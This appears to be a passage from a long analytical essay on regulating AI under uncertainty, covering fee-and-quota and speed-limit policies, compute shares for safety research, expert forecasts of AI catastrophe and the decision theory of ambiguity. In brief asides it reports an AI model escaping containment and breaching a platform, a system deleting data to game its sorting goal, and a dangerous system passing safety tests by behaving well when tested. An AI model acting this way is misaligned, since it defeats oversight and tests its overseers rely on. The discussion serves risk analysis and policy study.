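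Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the result to a regulator who receives evidence as the technology develops and a developer who knows at least as much as the regulator. The best policy is still a fixed fee with a quota, but the quota now changes with the regulator's own beliefs. If new evidence lowered the chance of harm to 5% and the regulator expected no further evidence, the quota in the example would rise to about 2.8. A company's unsupported assurance that its system is safe should not change the quota.

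### A speed limit for technology

The 2024 model has no role for time, because the developer learns only by developing further. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows both learning by doing and learning by waiting. Larger-scale use may reveal a danger, and so may another year at the same scale. The two can also interact, as when a side effect appears only after many people have used something for a long time.

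The regulator now cares only about the public's payoff and gets no benefit from revenue. The recommended policy is an *adaptive speed limit*, which caps the scale of the technology at each date and charges nothing below the cap. Evidence from use or waiting can change later caps. The SAFE AI Act has a similar provision for limiting how fast AI capabilities grow.

The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. In the two-year example with laboratory tests, it would allow only Delay in the first year and full release in the second if the tests were clean.

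The proof that no policy has a better worst case starts with a developer who knows only what the regulator knows. With such a developer, no system of taxes or limits can do better than the regulator making every decision itself, so no policy can guarantee more than this direct control would achieve.

The speed limit also achieves this value with every other developer. The developer can't exceed the cap, so it can only depart from it by going more slowly. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the developer is more willing to gamble than the public, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. If private information leads this developer to slow down, the public has at least as strong a reason to want the slowdown. A slower developer therefore never leaves the public worse off, on average, than direct control would.

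This covers any private information and any preferences of the assumed kind, so the regulator doesn't have to ask developers what they know or estimate how much they care about other people.

Other policies can offer the same guarantee, for example by adding payments below the cap. But if the technology has finitely many levels, the speed limit is the only one that is also *time-consistent*, meaning that the regulator can never later replace the rest of the policy with one that is at least as good against every possible developer and better against some. A legislature can't bind its successors, so a policy is more credible if they will have no reason to rewrite it.

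Koh and Sanguanmoo think the six-month pause that many public figures called for in 2023 looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. They don't claim that AI needs a speed limit now, and they leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how anyone would enforce them.

### The starting probability is still agreed

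In both papers by Koh and Sanguanmoo, the regulator and the developer agree on the initial probability that the technology is harmful. Only the developer's learning and preferences are ambiguous. The policies are therefore robust to uncertainty about what the developer knows and wants, but not to disagreement about how dangerous AI is, which is the subject of most public argument.

Disagreement about the chance of harm, p, greatly affects the quota. In the numerical example, the best quota is about 7.3 if p is 1%, but only 1 if p is 20%. The speed limit changes as much. With laboratory tests, the regulator in the two-year example would allow full release at once if p were 1%, but if p were 20% it would require a year's delay and then allow only a staged release, even after clean tests.

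Without an agreed prior, the regulator needs one of the rules from earlier sections:

- Under maxmin expected utility, the quota would be 1, because the public does worst when harm is most likely.
- Under maximality, every quota from 1 to about 7.3 would be permissible, because each is best at some probability in the range.
- A Bayesian regulator would average the probabilities and use the quota for the average.

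The upper-bound argument would also need revision, because it compares every policy with what the regulator would do if it were in charge, and regulators who assign different probabilities would act differently.

### Dividing a laboratory's computing power

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines how an AI company divides its computing power (compute) among research that makes its models more capable, research that makes them safer, and serving customers. If a regulator wants more safety research, the compute has to come from one of the other two uses.

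Gan takes much of the scenario from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario begins when AI can automate coding and ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms top human experts. At full speed, the company spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers, and the chance of permanently losing control of AI is 75%.

The danger at any moment has two sources. Some builds up with every month that people use a model of a given capability, and some comes with each step to a stronger model. Safety research reduces both by adding to a stock of knowledge, S:

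hazard = (risk from use + risk per step × speed) × e^(−S).

Slowing capability research therefore gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also exposes people to the risks of the current level for longer.

The regulator minimises the chance of catastrophe while limiting what customers lose. In the main case, customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. No capability may arrive more than a year late.

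Raising safety's share of compute to 14.8% throughout, by taking it from customers, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Imposing the same total loss on customers early lowers it to 51%. Safety then starts with more than a third of the compute and returns to 5% about halfway through the capability gains. Acting early works better because safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger, and customers lose less while models are still relatively weak. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, acting early lowers it to 14%. In both cases, acting early cuts the total hazard by about half.

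These are results of a scenario, not estimates of what safety research would achieve. Gan assumes the compute shares and sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the 75% to 40%. The 40% figure also comes from the AI Futures Project, which applied it to a different policy.

Where the compute for extra safety work should come from depends largely on whether compute freed from capability research at the end can serve customers. If it can, delay hurts customers, and the compute for safety should come from their share alone. If it can't, capability research should give up some compute too. The answer also changes if capability research already takes more than about 64% of compute. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, although that figure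 includes free users and internal use.

### Choosing before anyone knows how safety research works

Gan then drops the assumption that the regulator knows how well safety research works, and considers 13 possibilities. In some, safety research is less productive or loses value as models grow stronger. In others, danger continues after the 18 months. In three of the 13, safety research also makes models more capable, which Gan calls *spillover*.

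The regulator must choose fixed shares in advance and uses minimax regret. Regret is the difference, in percentage points, between the chance of catastrophe under the chosen shares and the lowest chance that someone who knew which possibility was true could achieve with fixed shares.

| Services customers give up | Can customers use the freed compute? | Capability research | Safety research | Largest regret | Largest regret without spillover |
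|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | Yes | 50.0% | 14.5% | 5.90 | 0.00 |
| 34.5% | Yes | 49.5% | 30.5% | 6.52 | 0.28 |
| 69.1% | Yes | 36.5% | 41.5% | 7.78 | 0.17 |
| 11.5% | No | 41.0% | 14.0% | 4.86 | 0.15 |
| 34.5% | No | 29.5% | 27.0% | 7.37 | 0.10 |
| 69.1% | No | 21.5% | 41.0% | 8.36 | 0.17 |

Without spillover, the regulator loses almost nothing by committing in advance, because it knows which divisions of compute are feasible and nearly the same one is best whether or not safety research is productive. With spillover, extra safety work also speeds up capability research, so customers lose less under the policy than expected. An informed regulator would have used the difference for more safety work.

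In the first row, finding out whether spillover exists would cut the largest regret from 5.90 to zero, while finding out whether safety research is weak would not reduce it. This suggests that regulators should study how far safety work advances capabilities before they try to measure exactly how productive it is.

A policy can have low regret and still carry a high risk of catastrophe. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in Gan's baseline, the policy in the first row has zero regret, but the chance of catastrophe is 96.75%. Measuring regret in percentage points also makes choices look alike when every option is close to certain disaster. The exercise covers only fixed shares, so it doesn't show what a regulator would lose by committing to a schedule that puts safety first.

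### Rivals and enforcement

The models differ in what they let the regulator know.

| Model | What the regulator knows | What is unknown | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Probability, timing and size of harm | Whether a disaster will come | Adopt gradually |
| Gans | Probability and size of harm | Whether the technology is harmful | Adopt faster if use reveals harm and society can reverse it |
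| Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024 | Starting probability of harm | What the developer will learn | Fixed fee and hard quota |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026 | Starting probability of harm | What the developer will learn and wants | Adaptive speed limit |
| Gan | The risk scenario and 13 possible kinds of safety research | Which kind is true | Fixed shares with small regret |

None of these models includes a rival that responds to the policy. Koh and Sanguanmoo model the regulation of a single developer. So does Gan, whose 12-month limit on delay represents a competitor about a year behind. A speed limit on one company could let another with weaker safeguards take the lead. The guarantee covers only the regulated company's technology, so it would not protect the public from the other company's.

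Enforcement also receives little attention. A quota has to be set on something the regulator can measure. Koh and Sanguanmoo mention the number of operations used to train a model, but that is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Gan's policy is even harder to check, because an inspector would have to distinguish safety research from capability research, and some work is both because of spillover.

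Companies don't yet keep the necessary records. Gan reports that Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool and estimates, from one week of approximate labels, that about 6% of its research compute goes to safety. September's voluntary accord requires companies to monitor their models and accept independent audits, but it sets no minimum share of compute for safety research.

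## Whether the probability of an AI catastrophe can be estimated

The regulators in these models all start from a given probability of harm. Acemoglu and Lensman doubled a figure from a survey of AI experts, and Gan took 75% from a forecasting group's scenario. If such figures are as reliable as an insurer's fire statistics, the developer faces ordinary risk. If they support only a range, the developer faces bounded uncertainty. If they don't support even a range, the range of 1% to 20% is unfounded, and so is any choice that depends on it.

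### Forecasts of extinction

The most elaborate early attempt to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, and specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. They debated and could earn money by persuading each other.

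The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, three quarters of them said 1% or less, and few people in either group changed their minds.

In spring 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. Among other things, they estimated the probability that more than 60% of humanity would die within some five-year period before 2100. The worried group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. Much of the disagreement came from broader differences in worldview, so new facts about AI may not resolve it.

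Surveys reach more people but give them less time to think. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. They randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the question about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI advances cause it? | 5% | 16.2% |
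| Will AI advances cause it within 100 years? | 5% | 14.4% |
| Will human inability to control AI cause it? | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so the third answer should not be higher than the first, but its median is twice as high. Wording affects the general public's estimates even more. Grace and colleagues mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on the question's wording. Their estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of some unlikely events for comparison.

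Only 15% of the researchers invited to the survey took part. If those who replied were unusually worried or relaxed, the medians are off by an unknown amount.

### The 2026 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

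| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Asking about each scenario separately is better than asking for a single number, because some people who disagree about the danger may disagree only about the speed of progress. These figures can't show whether experts have become more worried since 2022, because killing a tenth of humanity is a much lower threshold than extinction.

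Forecasters consider smaller disasters far more likely. The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster was more pessimistic on this question, at 70%.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and could revise their answers over three rounds. They estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from each of 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies took no further precautions. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

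That seems to contradict the panel's estimate of 1% or less by 2030, but here a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion or something intangible such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. News reports can easily omit such definitions. *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (Axios, 2026) described the result as a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm "that could kill millions". Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages summarise experts' beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

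### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction by 2100 yet, but the tournament also included short-run questions. By 2025 the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both the specialists and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists had given this a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four such measures of AI progress, the specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

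The forecasting record doesn't show whose estimates of extinction risk to trust. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both overestimated progress in climate technology. Individual participants' short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk. The superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk may still have depended partly on expecting slow progress, and if so, the superforecasters should now raise them.

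Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a similar result from a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers. Their median forecast for the best AI score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were less accurate about effects outside the laboratory. They expected three leading AI companies to have annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. People who expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

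### Reference classes, theories and track records

Narayanan and Kapoor argued against such estimates in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which Tokson was answering. They object to basing restrictions on figures that nobody can justify, not to assigning probabilities to unique events in general.

Most estimates of risk come from a *reference class*, a group of similar past events. An insurer, for example, can estimate a driver's risk from accidents among drivers in the same city. For AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these can be used to estimate how likely it is that someone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

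A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and calculate how much dust a large one would throw up. We have no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters of an AI catastrophe are guessing, because they have neither past cases nor a theory to work from.

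Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good track record is almost no help in judging whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who answer many questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event.

The second forecaster goes wrong only on the 1% of questions where the true probability is below 1%. Under the logarithmic score, a standard way to grade forecasts, the average penalty on those questions is itself only about 0.01. Averaged over all questions, the difference between the forecasters is therefore around 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Luck makes scores vary much more than that, with a variance of about 0.1. Over N questions, the effect of luck on the average score is roughly

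√(0.1 / N),

which falls to 0.0001 when N is 10 million. Making it clearly smaller than the difference takes about 100 million forecasts. With the Brier score, another common measure, it takes about a trillion.

This calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both almost equally, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. About 1,000 would be enough if every question concerned an event with a probability below 1%. As an extreme example, someone who gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated one-in-a-million events should expect about three of them to happen, and will almost certainly see none. Testing forecasters on rare events is therefore hard, but possible if there are hundreds of comparable events. Human extinction has no comparable events, so the main obstacle is the lack of a reference class.

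Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Forecasters graded by the logarithmic score also have a reason to avoid very low numbers, since anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that happens receives an infinite penalty. These suspicions are reasonable, but nobody has measured the bias.

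### Replies to the critique

Tokson answers that the probability of extinction by AI can be estimated by multiplying the probabilities of its parts, which have precedents even though the whole does not. AI already beats people at chess and many other tasks, which helps in judging whether it could do so at everything. One AI system was supposed to sort data quickly but learned to delete the data instead, which is evidence about how often systems pursue the wrong goal. Another precedent is that humans have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level.

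This shows that estimates need not be arbitrary, but multiplying probabilities compounds their uncertainty. Suppose the evidence supports a 50–90% chance of AI that surpasses people at everything, a 10–50% chance that such an AI would have harmful goals, and a 5–40% chance that it would then destroy humanity. The product is between 0.25% and 18%, and each of the developer's three options is best for some probability in that range.

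Others defend stating numbers even when they are little better than guesses, because numbers make beliefs easier to examine. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. The sceptic also sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the chance of catastrophe to one in a thousand after such an attack. These figures are inconsistent, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's overall estimate. Saying only that the risk was "very low" would have hidden the mistake. But consistent numbers can still be wrong, so this is a better argument for using probabilities in discussion than for basing laws on them.

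A reader commenting on the essay objected that the unreliability of risk estimates weakens the case against restricting AI as well as the case for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction, but it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate that risk. They prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

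They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom, but that is a political principle, and Druzin and his co-authors would put the burden on developers. Rejecting the forecasts therefore doesn't favour release over delay.

Another reader raised a problem that would remain even if the forecasts were accurate. A policymaker needs to know how likely a catastrophe is under each policy, but most forecasts give a single figure that includes the forecaster's guess about what governments will do. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% without restrictions and 1% with them, and forecasters are 90% sure that governments will impose them. Their forecast should then be 2.9%. A government that mistook this for the risk without restrictions might drop the restrictions that made the figure low. The concern is realistic, because the median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 50%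 chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

### From many estimates to a range or an average

If the developer still wants to use the forecasts, it could keep the differing estimates as a set of priors. It would then have to decide whose estimates to include and how many extreme ones to leave out.

Language models' estimates vary much less than researchers' do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports how 241 language models answered the first question from the researchers' survey. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0 to 70% for the researchers. The models were probably repeating an average of what people had written, since 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or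 forecasters. Kauk warns that they may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

The table shows what the developer would choose if it treated each group's estimates as the range for p. This is only an illustration, because p is the chance that one system is dangerous, while the forecasts are about AI as a whole.

| Whose estimates | Range | Maxmin expected utility | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
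| Superforecasters, middle half | about 0 to 1% | Proceed | Proceed |
| AI specialists in the tournament, middle half | 0.25% to 12% | Staged | Staged |
| Language models, middle 90% | 3.5% to 15.8% | Delay | Staged |
| AI researchers, middle 90% | 0 to 70% | Delay | Delay |

The choice of group matters more here than the choice of rule. A range built this way is less reliable than the word "bounded" suggests, because its limits depend on which people the developer consulted and how many of them it left out.

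The other way is to combine the estimates into one number, as a Bayesian would. The middle half of the specialists' estimates runs from 0.25% to 12%. The arithmetic mean of those two endpoints is about 6.1%, at which the developer should choose Staged. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1.7%, at which the developer should choose Proceed.

The arithmetic mean is right if one of the two specialists has the correct probability and each is equally likely to be that person. The geometric mean makes more sense if both are trying to judge the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The geometric mean is very sensitive to low estimates. If the lower specialist said one in a billion instead of 0.25%, the arithmetic mean would still be about 6%, but the geometric mean would fall to about 0.001%.

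A median limits the influence of extreme answers. On the tournament's short-run questions, the participants' median forecasts were considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. Taking the median works when people's mistakes cancel out, but it fails if most of them share a bias. It also doesn't show how many people are very worried. In the researchers' survey, the median was 5%, which would favour Staged, while the mean was 16.2%, which would favour Delay.

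### Harms nobody has imagined

All these forecasts concern disasters that someone thought to ask about. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the harder problem with advanced AI is unawareness. It divides possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but that have not happened, and those that have happened.

They propose moving as many as possible from the first class to the second. Teams of writers would invent detailed scenarios, and insurance underwriters would estimate how often each might happen and what it would cost. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process regularly.

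American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 the federal programme that backs terrorism insurance asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb in Atlanta. It specified the street corner, 100 pounds of explosive, the amount of radioactive caesium and the direction of the wind. No such attack has happened, but an insurer can count the insured buildings and workers in the area it would affect.

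The simplest version of the model adds up the losses from all the catastrophes that occur in a given period:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t and each Z is the loss from one of them. The expected loss per year is the yearly rate of catastrophes multiplied by the average loss. Suppose observed AI accidents happen twice a year and cost $10 million each, for an expected $20 million a year. If the writers then describe an attack that would cost $50 billion, and the underwriters put its chance at 1% a year, it adds $500 million. An analyst who relied only on past accidents would have missed 96% of the expected loss from known and imagined events.

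Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. This seems wise, since people tend to find a story more believable with each added detail, although every detail makes it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the process to calm some fears, because a scenario that requires many unlikely steps should get a low probability.

A team that has written 500 scenarios doesn't know whether it has covered most of the danger or very little of it. The underwriters also face the problem that Narayanan and Kapoor described. They can estimate the cost of a bomb in Atlanta from property records, but they have no records for estimating the yearly chance of a lasting loss of control over AI. Writing such scenarios turns unawareness into Knightian uncertainty rather than risk. This is still useful, because people can start preparing for a danger once they know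 about it.

### Which parts can be measured

The best statistics cover harms that happen often. Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The 2026 panel's median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The figures include crimes committed without AI, so they don't isolate AI's contribution, but anyone can check the forecasts every year and correct them, so an insurer could use them.

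Tests of dangerous capabilities show what a system can do, not how often people will be harmed, and their results go out of date quickly. Carpenter and colleagues report that in an early RAND exercise, access to a language model made little difference to teams planning a biological attack. During 2025, OpenAI raised its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear weapons risk from medium to high. The median forecaster in the survey that Epoch AI analysed had given this change only a 30% chance.

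Temporary losses of control have begun to be observed. In July 2026, according to Axios, an OpenAI model broke out of its containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This proves that such an escape is possible, but a single case gives only a very rough idea of how often escapes will happen and no idea of how often people would fail to regain control. Permanent loss of control and extinction have no observed frequencies, and the available probability estimates are opinions.

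Tests can still put an upper limit on the probability of a disaster that nobody has observed. Suppose a disaster requires that a system can escape, that it tries to, and that nobody stops it. The chance of all three can't be higher than the chance of any one of them. If tests leave at most a 3% chance that the system can escape, the chance of this disaster is also at most 3%. That is below the 4.1% at which Proceed stops being the best option, so the developer doesn't need to estimate the chances of the other two steps. But once tests show that a system can escape, they no longer provide this limit, and the probability depends on the system's goals and on people's ability to stop it, which are much harder to measure.

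## Whether ambiguity aversion is rational

If nobody can measure how likely an AI system is to have harmful goals, a developer may want to be more cautious than any single estimate would justify. Savage's followers think this caution is a mistake. Their best arguments concern people who make several decisions in a row or learn something between decisions.

### A plan that reverses itself

Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. A player who follows maxmin expected utility plans to bet on "black or yellow", which has a 2/3 chance of winning, rather than on "red or yellow", whose chance may be as low as 1/3.

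Suppose someone draws the ball and announces whether it is yellow before the player bets. If it is, both bets win. If it is not, and the urn holds *k* black balls, the chances are

red: 30/(30 + *k*), black: *k*/(30 + *k*).

As *k* goes from 0 to 60, the chance of red falls from 1 to 1/3 and the chance of black rises from 0 to 2/3. The lowest chance is now 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the player switches to red.

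The player could have predicted this switch. Economists call it *dynamic inconsistency* when people make a plan, learn only what they expected to learn, and then no longer want to carry the plan out. A Bayesian who updates correctly never does this, because a Bayesian who thinks black is more likely than red will still think so after hearing that the ball is not yellow.

Machina and Siniscalchi show how the switch can leave the player worse off. Before the announcement, the player may stop and take an even chance of winning $100 instead. Continuing and then betting on black would give them a 2/3 chance. But they know that if they continue they will bet on red, which guarantees only a 1/3 chance, so they stop and take the even chance.

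### Three remedies and their prices

The problem comes from giving up the sure-thing principle. Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* explains that a theory can have any two of these features, but not all three: it allows every attitude to ambiguity, it makes later choices depend only on what may still happen, and it guarantees that people carry out their plans. Each remedy therefore gives up at least part of one feature.

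The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff propose that the player stick to the plan. The player then bets on black because yellow would have paid $100, but would have bet on red if yellow had paid nothing. A prize the player can no longer win therefore affects the choice. Under maxmin expected utility, black is at least as good as red only if the player also disregards every urn with fewer than 15 black balls, even though the announcement does not rule those urns out. Siniscalchi objects that ambiguity is supposed to depend on a person's information, which is the same whatever yellow would have paid.

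Siniscalchi prefers planning ahead, where the player predicts their own later choices and picks the best plan they will actually follow. This is coherent, but it leads the player in the example to stop and take the even chance. Such a player would also pay to have someone else hold them to the original plan.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead restrict the set of priors. Their condition, *rectangularity*, requires the set to include every combination of an admissible chance of yellow with an admissible chance of red if the ball is not yellow. The urn's set fails this condition, because an urn with few yellow balls must have many black ones. Adding the missing combinations would mean allowing for an urn with 90 red balls, which the player knows is impossible. The lowest chance would then be 0 for black or yellow and 1/3 for red or yellow, so the player would prefer to bet on red or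 yellow from the start. This avoids the reversal, but the player must ignore the fact that exactly 60 balls are black or yellow.

The condition is harmless when the news has nothing to do with the urn. For example, if a fair coin toss determines which pair of bets the player faces, the player can make Ellsberg's usual choices both before and after the toss.

A different updating rule doesn't remove the problem either. Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed keeping only the priors that made the news most likely. "Not yellow" is most likely if all 60 unknown balls are black, so the player now gives black a 2/3 chance and keeps to the plan of betting on it. But if yellow pays nothing, the player plans to bet on red, and the same rule makes them switch to black after the news.

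### When free information hurts

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers a Bayesian's expected utility. In symbols,

E[max over options of E(u | result)] ≥ max over options of E(u).

The left side is the expected value of seeing a result and then choosing, and the right side is the expected value of choosing without it. After seeing the result, a Bayesian can still take the option they would have taken anyway. They switch only if another option now looks better, so on average they expect to do at least as well as they would have without the result. The theorem assumes that looking at the result costs nothing and affects the outcome only through the choice.

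It fails for the maxmin player, who values the urn game at 2/3 without the announcement and at 1/3 with it. An even stranger case is *dilation*, in which a range of probabilities widens no matter what a person learns. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and an unrelated event has an unknown probability *g*. A friend who knows both results says only whether they match. They match if the coin landed heads and the event happened, or if the coin landed tails and the event didn't happen.

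The chance of a match is g/2 + (1 − g)/2, which is always one half. The chance that the coin landed heads *and* the event happened is g/2. If the friend reports a match, the chance of heads is therefore

(g/2) / (1/2) = g.

If the friend reports a mismatch, the chance of heads is 1 − *g*. When *g* could be anything from 0 to 1, either report changes the chance of heads from exactly one half to anything from 0 to 1. A maxmin player who valued a bet on heads at one half now values it at nothing, and would have paid not to hear the report.

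Defenders of imprecise probabilities can reply that the wider range for heads is correct. After a match, the coin landed heads if and only if the event happened, so anyone who can't justify a precise probability for the event can't justify one for heads either. This is a good reply about belief, but the player still has to explain why they would pay to avoid learning something true.

Safety tests can have the same effect. Suppose everyone agrees that the developer's system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and someone offers a free test. Safe systems pass it half the time. Nobody knows what share *r* of dangerous systems pass, because a dangerous system might detect that it is being tested and behave well. After a pass, the chance of danger is

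0.1r / (0.1r + 0.45),

which lies between 0 and 18.2%. A failure gives the same range, with 1 − r in place of r.

| Option | Expected utility before the test | Lowest expected utility after either result |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −10 | −100 |
| Staged | 33 | 2.7 |
| Delay | 18 | 16.4 |

A maxmin developer would choose Staged without the test and Delay after it, whether the system passed or failed. But always delaying is worth 18, compared with 33 for always staging, whatever *r* is. The free test therefore leaves the developer 15 points worse off under every admissible prior. A Bayesian whose average estimate of *r* was one half would learn nothing from the test and choose Staged.

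If the developer knew that exactly one dangerous system in ten passes, the same test would raise the expected value from 33 to 44. A pass would lower the chance of danger to 2.2%, which favours Proceed, and a failure would raise it to 16.7%, which favours Delay. An ambiguity-averse regulator should therefore find out how often dangerous systems pass a test before relying on its results.

A related problem is that waiting for evidence is much less useful to a maxmin developer than to a Bayesian. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, 20 years without a disaster can lower the chance that a system is dangerous from 20% to 8.4%. But if a dangerous system might also go indefinitely without causing a disaster, the chance after 20 years is anywhere from 8.4% to 20%. A Bayesian would still give the disaster-free years some weight, but a maxmin developer looks only at the top of that range and is no closer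 to releasing the system.

Siniscalchi argues that people who reject the news are trading the value of information against the value of *commitment*, the ability to hold themselves to a plan, so their choice doesn't show a dislike of information. He changes the urn game so that a player without the announcement must choose between a bet that wins on red or yellow, worth 1/3, and a bet that wins only on black, worth 0. With the announcement, the player could win on yellow and bet on black otherwise, which is worth 2/3. A player who could commit to this plan would want the announcement. One who couldn't would switch from black to red and end up with 1/3, the same as without the announcement.

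This explains the behaviour, and a developer who could commit to a staged release would lose nothing by taking the test. But people can't always avoid information. If a newspaper published the test result, a developer who couldn't commit to a staged release would lose the 15 points anyway.

Bradley and Steele, who defended imprecise probabilities against Elga, accept that Good's theorem fails when probabilities are imprecise. They favour rules that permit people to avoid free evidence over rules that require them to avoid it. Under maximality, for example, all three options are acceptable after the developer's test, so the developer doesn't have to switch to Delay. But the developer still may, and so may make a choice that was worse under every prior when viewed from the start.

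### Tossing a coin

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa objected in 1961 that people can often remove ambiguity themselves. Ellsberg also described a choice between two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. But a player can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in the unknown urn. If a share *s* of its balls is black, the chance of winning is

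s/2 + (1 − s)/2 = 1/2,

exactly as in the known urn. Anyone who can do this has no reason to pay extra for known odds.

The trick works only if the player judges the whole procedure rather than the bet they hold after the toss. In an example from Soares, his friend thinks that a suspicious coin has between a 40% and 60% chance of landing heads. The friend can pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1.10 on heads, or 50 cents for one that pays $1.10 on tails. At the least favorable probability in his range, either ticket loses 6 cents on average, so he refuses each.

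Now suppose that a fair coin decides which ticket he gets, and he must accept or refuse before the toss. His average gain is 5 cents whatever the suspicious coin's bias, so he accepts. If he saw the toss first, he would refuse either ticket. He would therefore prefer not to see it, so randomising again leads him to turn down free information.

It also requires options that can hedge each other, and the developer has none. Choosing between Proceed and Delay by a coin toss has an expected utility of 60 − 560p, which still runs from 54.4 to −52 across the developer's range for p. A release that could endanger everyone also happens only once, so people would live with whichever policy the toss selected, and officials would have to explain why they chose it that way.

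### The 2009 debate

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that Ellsberg's choices are irrational. They say that anyone who accepts these choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists find absurd, such as avoiding information or letting money already spent affect a decision.

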